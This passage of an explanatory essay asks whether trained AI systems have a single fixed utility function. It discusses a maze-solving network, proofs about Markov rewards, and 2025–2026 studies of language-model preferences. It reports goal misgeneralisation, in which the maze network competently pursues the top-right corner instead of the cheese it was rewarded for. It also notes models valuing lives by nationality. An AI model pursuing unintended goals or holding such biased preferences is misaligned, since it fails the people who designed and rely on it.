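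Straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting of the three factors for shard theory. An agent that wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care only about the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. If cheese is more attractive when it merely looks close, that suggests a learned response to the sight of it. But the evidence is thin. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers were less sure of its influence than of the number of steps. Across 13 networks trained with the cheese in corner blocks of different sizes, it had no estimated effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

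### Writing down a single function

A utility function that assigns 1 to reaching the cheese and 0 to everything else doesn't describe this network, since it often passes the cheese by. But a defender of the single function could include both destinations and a discount for distance. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 6, and each step of delay reduces these values by 5%. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth

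6 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 3.6.

Cheese 5 steps away is worth about 7.7, so the network should take it, but cheese 25 steps away is worth about 2.8, so the network should go to the corner instead. The network's choice depends on the context even though the function never changes.

This function also predicts that the network will choose the cheese more often when the corner is further away. But predictions based only on the number of steps from the decision square to the corner were right 70.9% of the time, which is slightly worse than always guessing cheese. This is evidence against the function, though the other distances also vary from maze to maze and could hide an effect.

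The defender can do better by borrowing the researchers' own method. They used logistic regression, which has the same formula as the logit model of noisy choice. If we set the utility of the corner at 0, their prediction rule becomes

u(cheese) = b − c₁r − c₂s − c₃e,

where r is the straight line from the cheese to the corner, s is the number of steps to the cheese, e is the straight line to the cheese, and the other letters are fixed positive numbers. All three distances can be read off the maze, so this is a single fixed function over maze states. It has only four numbers to fit, and it predicted about 82% of the network's choices in mazes that the researchers had not used to fit it.

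The evidence for several context-dependent goals therefore fits a single random utility model just as well. We can describe the network as having two goals whose strengths depend on the layout, or one utility function in which the value of cheese depends on the layout. Both descriptions predict the same choices in these mazes, so we can't use those choices to decide which is better. But the single function has to include the layout, because a function of only the network's final location ("cheese" or "corner") would miss most of what the researchers found.

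A utility function that assigns 1 to whichever square the network reaches in each maze and 0 to the rest would fit its behavior perfectly. But like Shah's function over histories, it would predict nothing about a new maze.

### Editing the network

If the network has separate goals, it may be possible to change one without changing the other. About halfway through its computation, the network holds 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids in which the high values track the cheese's position.

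To check what these grids do, the researchers replaced the grids' contents with those from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The grids therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

The researchers could also steer the network by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This control was partial, and it was weaker for squares far from the usual route to the corner. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of a correct step towards the chosen square was about 0.65 when they edited one grid and 0.70 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.70, the network would complete a ten-step route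 without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could recover from some mistakes. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in its activity. Subtracting this difference while the network was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese. They computed a similar difference for the top-right corner, and adding it made the network more likely to go there. Applying both edits together produced both effects. This supports the idea of separate goals, but each edit worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese difference didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

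The cheese edits may instead have changed what the network detects, not how much cheese matters to it, since subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Likewise, a network that goes to the wrong square after an edit may be wrongly detecting cheese there. The utility function could then stay fixed while the equivalent of a false belief changed the behaviour, as with the rats that drank lithium because it tasted like sodium. To show that an edit changes a goal, researchers would have to show that the network still detects the cheese correctly but gives it a different weight.

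Later work has looked for plans as well as goals. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that the network represents the routes that it and the boxes will take, and that editing these representations changes what it does. This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to. But an agent could also plan towards a goal that changes with context, so planning alone doesn't show that it has a fixed utility function.

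### The reward is not the learned goal

The reward in the maze was a fixed function over states, with 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else, but the network didn't learn to maximise it in all mazes. Training did little to make the network distinguish the cheese from the top-right corner. Two other networks, trained with the cheese always in the corner square or always in the two-by-two block around it, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region at all.

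AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. This behaviour is consistent with shard theory, in which a reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent wants. *Shard Theory* points out that most people avoid heroin even though they know how strongly it would activate their reward circuits. They avoid it because addiction would harm other things they value.

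The failure to learn the intended goal doesn't settle DragonGod's claim, because the network could still have a different utility function. A programmer could also easily give a machine a fixed goal by writing a maze solver that always takes the shortest route to the cheese. In the comments under *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod agreed that people can program utility maximisers in simple virtual environments, but argued that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated one for the real world. A commenter replied that one could always put a learned mind inside a loop that scores its plans by a fixed goal, though this would be inefficient and usually a bad idea.

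### Tasks that no reward over states can express

The designers could write down a reward that matched the task of finding the cheese. But in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that can depend on the present state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. A reward expresses a task if it makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one.

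One of their examples has only two states and two actions. We can picture a robot that goes back and forth between a red room and a blue room, pressing a left or right button on each visit. The task is to use different buttons in the two rooms, and it doesn't matter which button goes with which room. Let V(left, right) be the total reward for pressing left in the red room and right in the blue room. Whatever the rewards are,

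V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right),

because each side adds up the rewards for both buttons in both rooms. If the two acceptable policies were better than the two unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. No Markov reward can therefore express the task.

A utility function can still fit the behaviour of a robot doing the task. If the robot always presses left in the red room and right in the blue room, a reward of 1 for each of those actions fits perfectly. But if we jammed the left button in the red room, a robot that maximised this reward would still press right in the blue room, while one that cared about using different buttons would switch to left.

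Adding memory to the state solves the problem, as it did for the neighbour who alternates between coffee and tea. If the state includes the last button pressed, we can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other one. We could also replace the single function with several rewards, as with the pizza committee. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of separate Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, one reward could count left presses and another right presses, and we could accept only policies that earn some of each.

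Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express, so such tasks aren't limited to specially designed examples. They also developed an efficient method that determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They started with preferences over histories and lotteries between them. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function over histories represents them, and we can define the reward for each step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened. To make it depend only on the latest observation and action,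 we need a fifth axiom.

The axiom concerns what happens when we add the same first step t to two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. The first step may make the difference between the futures matter less, or not at all, but it can't reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward can represent them, with γ acting as the discount factor.

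The robot's task violates the fifth axiom because in the blue room the robot should prefer the opposite of what it pressed in the red room, whether that was left or right. The musician who wants to play a whole song also violates it if the last note is worth playing only when he has played the rest. But the homeostatic theory's reward fits this framework because it depends only on the body's state before and after each step.

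A dislike of risk can also make the past matter. Suppose a coin toss gives a player 0 or 1 point, and she can then take another 0 or 1. She scores a strategy by its average total minus 3 times the variance, a measure of how much the total varies. If she always takes 1, her total is equally likely to be 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.75. If she takes 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, her total is always 1, so the score is 1. So her best choice depends on the toss, even though her options are the same either way. A Markov reward can produce this behavior only if the state includes her points so far, in which case we can reward her for finishing with a total of 1.

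## Language models asked to choose between outcomes

Researchers had to infer the maze-solving network's goals from its movements, but they can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in these models by repeatedly making them choose between two outcomes from a set of 510. The outcomes covered subjects from world politics and religion to the legal rights of AI systems.

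They then fitted a random utility model. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns larger values into higher probabilities. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and each σ² is 0.5, the language model should choose A about 84% of the time.

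Mazeika and colleagues reported that the choices were mostly transitive and stable, that one set of utilities described them well, and that larger, more capable models were more coherent. Some models had unintended preferences, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above others. If these utilities governed everything the models do, the models would come close to the strong coherence that DragonGod thought deep learning was unlikely to produce.

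### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such utilities affect how models work. They fitted the same kind of utility model to choices by seven language models, separately for outcomes about religions, animals, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case. Some of these choices may have been easy, because most outcomes stated how many people or animals would be saved.

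Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, in pairs. Its instructions said that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For one piece in each pair, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the instructions:

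| First piece | Second piece | First piece judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. It was no better when the two outcomes differed more in utility, or when the models could reason before writing essays, the only task on which the researchers tested reasoning.

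A utility maximiser that loses nothing by trying harder would write as well as it can for any outcome it likes, so its pieces for two such outcomes would be equally good. This doesn't explain the models' results, because they wrote no better when promised an outcome they ranked high than when promised nothing. They could have written better, since a plea to try hard improved their work.

A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional, in which case its utilities could be real but irrelevant to the task. The models wrote worse in the same fictional competition when the cause was harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, the researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models could have written worse because of a learned reaction to harmful requests, without weighing outcomes.

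Models' preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A utility function that predicts which outcome a model picks therefore describes more than its answers to a questionnaire, but doesn't yet describe its decisions in general.

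### One noisy ranking or several

Even the answers to the questionnaire may not come from a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each question, presented the options in both orders and randomised their labels.

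In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers examined one wording and one order at a time. The researchers concluded that no single ranking could account for the choices if the noise affected every option in the same way.

That last condition matters because Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model in which the noise can differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with noise variances (σ²) of 3.9 for A and 0.1 for B and C. The formula predicts that B is chosen over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 71% of the time, although A has the highest average utility. These predictions violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the utilities are fixed.

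An actual cycle is harder to explain this way. In the runaway-car task, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If the measured percentages are reliable, no ranking with ordinary noise fits them. But this is one of 19,600 possible triples, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

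Chawla and colleagues proposed that models switch between several transitive rankings, as the gray jays might have. Each ranking has a fixed probability π of being used, and the choice follows it with some noise. Unlike the pizza committee, whose members all had to agree, only one ranking decides each answer. To summarise how many rankings a model uses, the researchers calculated an effective number,

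exp(−(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + …)).

Two rankings that are equally likely give 2, while two that apply 90% and 10% of the time give about 1.4.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
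| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Asterisks mark estimates where the fitting procedure didn't settle reliably. The highest figures may also be less reliable, because the researchers allowed at most five rankings, and in simulations their method recovered up to four well but did worse with five.

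One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations. In the runaway-car task, Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking and spared children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Describing the same model's choices about jokes took about three rankings, so a model can have a single ranking in one task and several in another.

In most combinations, mixtures predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking. They helped most with half-lives and the runaway car, and little or not at all with cities and jokes. But Chawla and colleagues compared them only with single rankings whose noise was the same for every option. They acknowledge that noise correlated between comparisons could look like a mixture.

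The questions about cities show that several rankings need not mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. OLMo 3 7B had a single ranking of half-lives, which the researchers suspect also reflects ignorance. A mixture by itself doesn't support DragonGod's idea of contextual values either, because the ranking is selected at random and nobody has identified a context that triggers each one.

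### A test of moral rankings

Wasson, Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion about mixtures in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. They used six sets of descriptions, ranging from most to least severe, and presented each set in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models.

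They didn't need to ask each question repeatedly. A language model assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next, so they could read off how likely it was to answer "1" or "2". They found that:

- 36 of the 60 sets (60%) fitted a single ranking, in the sense that the model always gave the higher-ranked violation at least a 50% chance.
- 8 sets (13%) still fitted when the required chance was 90%.
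- 13 sets (22%) fitted some mixture of rankings.

The 60% is far above chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and an agent that chose at random once from each pair would produce a complete ranking about once in 400 attempts.

A mixture fits fewer sets than a single ranking does because the two tests allow different kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a model always picks X over Y and Y over Z, but picks X over Z only half the time. The ranking X, Y, Z just passes the 50% test. A mixture fails because every ranking in it must place X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. Language models often give near-certain answers, so this requirement is hard to meet.

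Every mixture of the kind that Chawla and colleagues fitted must meet the same requirement, so none could fit the other 47 sets exactly. A mixture can still predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly. Chawla and colleagues also combined answers to several wordings and orders, which can create structure that isn't in the separate sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate sets.

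In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or changed whether or how the choices failed to fit a ranking. In one set, Grok ranked harm to people's physical safety as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. This also weakens the 60% figure, because a model that always picked the first description would appear to have a perfect ranking if the principles always came in the same order. The models seem to have some moral ordering, but a utility function over the wrongs alone leaves out the order of the descriptions, which often decides the answer.

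### Better outcomes, step by step

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into ladders of seven progressively better versions. A ladder about free speech, for example, might run from permission to criticise the government in private to full protection for journalists. They compared every version with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, making each comparison 20 times.

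A coherent model should pick the ladder outcome at least as often on each higher rung:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Across 16 model versions, only 59.5% of the sequences met this condition on average, and the best version reached 80.1%. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time, but their choices between a rung and something else didn't always follow that order.

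The same data contain evidence of orderly preferences. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula in which each step up a ladder adds the same amount to an outcome's appeal, then tested it on comparisons they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and another in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the rungs, this fell to 66.4%.

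Much of the apparent conflict comes from how many things have to go right at once. Suppose a model gets each step of a ladder in the right order 92% of the time, and mistakes on different steps are independent. It gets all six steps right only

0.92⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time. So a description can be right about most single comparisons even though two in five ladders contain a reversal.

High accuracy is also easier to achieve when most options are far apart. Suppose 100 outcomes are arranged in a row, and a model reliably prefers one outcome to another if they are more than five places apart but has no stable preference between closer ones. Only 485 of the 4,950 pairs are that close, so a ranking that correctly predicts just half of those choices can still predict about 95% of all choices. That is about as accurate as Zhou and Ackerman's utilities, though the model could have many cycles among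 close outcomes. Asking the same questions more often won't remove a cycle if the model repeats the same choices each time.

The ladder test allows no dip at all, so a model with one fixed utility function and some noise would sometimes fail. If its true chances of choosing two neighbouring rungs were 50% and 60%, it would choose the higher rung less often in about a fifth of experiments with 20 independent trials. A model can also pass by always preferring the outside outcome, whatever the rung. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from rung to rung and showed a statistically significant upward trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any version. This is consistent with a utility function in which the outside outcomes matter far more than anything on the ladder, but it is little evidence of how the model values the rungs.

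Noise probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because failure rates differed greatly by subject. With reasoning turned on, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements among the writers of their training texts. This would fit the idea of several rankings, but the ladder test doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

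### Portfolios, flights and hotel rooms

Investments are simpler to compare than moral outcomes because a few numbers describe each option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between portfolios, each with an expected return m and a standard deviation s, which measures how much the return varies. The models answered with a single letter. The researchers described each model by one number, β, in the utility function

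u = m − β(m² + s²).

A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With β at 0.003, the utilities are about 5.6 and 7.9, so the model should take the riskier portfolio. With β at 0.011, they are about 4.5 and −3.1, so it should take the safer one.

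This function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in internal scores for the seven models whose scores the researchers could read, after the researchers corrected for the position of the options. All twelve models preferred portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and their choices were transitive in 86% to 100% of the cases tested. These are among the best results for a single fixed function in the cases so far, and the function has only one parameter for attitude to risk.

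The models did less well when an irrelevant detail changed. When offered two identical portfolios labelled A and B, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one of the labels. This preference for a label costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical, but it can also decide choices between nearly equally good portfolios.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster measured this with an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 15, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, a factor of about 1.2. But Llama's choices depended only weakly on the quality of the portfolios, and a model that always chose at random would score 1. A low score may therefore reflect firm preferences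 whose strength varies with the options offered. The researchers concluded that the order of the models' preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not, much as Bateson found with starlings.

After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to adopt two chosen values of β, its choices closely matched those values. Deep learning can therefore produce a fixed utility function over a narrow set of options when a model is trained to have one. This result doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces one that covers everything a model does.

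Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied a stricter kind of consistency. Their team at Cornell University and the Georgia Institute of Technology gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose two flights each cost $300, and a model gives $400 as the most the person would pay for the first and $340 for the second. The second flight would then have to be $60 cheaper for the person to like both options equally. If the model answers $25 when asked for that discount directly, no assignment of dollar values to the flights fits all its answers.

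The researchers let each item have any value and averaged 15 answers to each question, so a misfit is unlikely to come from a badly chosen formula or ordinary noise. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of three markets and three descriptions of a person. For five models, no single set of values fitted any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the researchers could rule out a single set of values in only four groups, but its average misfit for hotels was the largest of all, at 45% of the typical price. Its answers probably varied so much that inconsistency was harder to detect.

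For flights and apartments, the average misfit was 2% to 6% of the price, so a single function would be a fair approximation. For hotels, it was at least 19%. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers, so the wording could change which offer a booking program bought.

These are judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are not evidence about what the models themselves prefer. They could be inconsistent guesses about a person who does have a utility function. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't test any people for comparison.

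### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Ajayi and colleagues' results don't support the claim that coherence rises with scale. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. The table shows how often each version passed the ladder test:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
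| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best both times, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent. If so, comparing models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Five of the six models tested with and without reasoning scored higher with it, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text scored 10.1%. The training that turns such a model into an assistant may therefore matter more than size or reasoning, though the researchers had to measure this version's choices differently.

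In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found that models satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble almost entirely by which paid more on average.

When the researchers told the same model to act as though it felt fear, it almost never gambled. A utility function over money alone can't describe the model in both conditions, though one that also includes the instructions might. But because a language model normally reads the whole conversation before each reply, such a function is informative only if we say in advance which details of the conversation may matter. The same is true of any agent that forgets nothing.

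Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that greater intelligence goes with less coherence. In a small survey, he asked scientists to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for an entity's behaviour. The scientists tended to judge the more intelligent entities less coherent.

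Coherence may mean something different for each kind of entity in this survey. An ant does few things, so it has few chances to contradict itself. A person has a job, friends and plans that can conflict, and a university's behaviour comes from thousands of people. The raters may have been measuring how varied an entity's behaviour is, or how much they knew about the entity.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, measured AI models' errors instead of relying on opinions. It divides error into bias, which is the same each time a model attempts a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. How it changed with model size depended on the task, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent.

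This measure can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model's error consists of 30 units of bias and 10 of variance, while a larger model's consists of 4 units of each. Incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, although the larger model's answers vary less. The measure also applies to tasks with a correct result, whereas the axioms apply to preferences, which need not have one. Reasoning could therefore make a model's choices between gambles more consistent, as Tak and colleagues found, even as variance accounts for a larger share of its remaining mistakes on long tasks.
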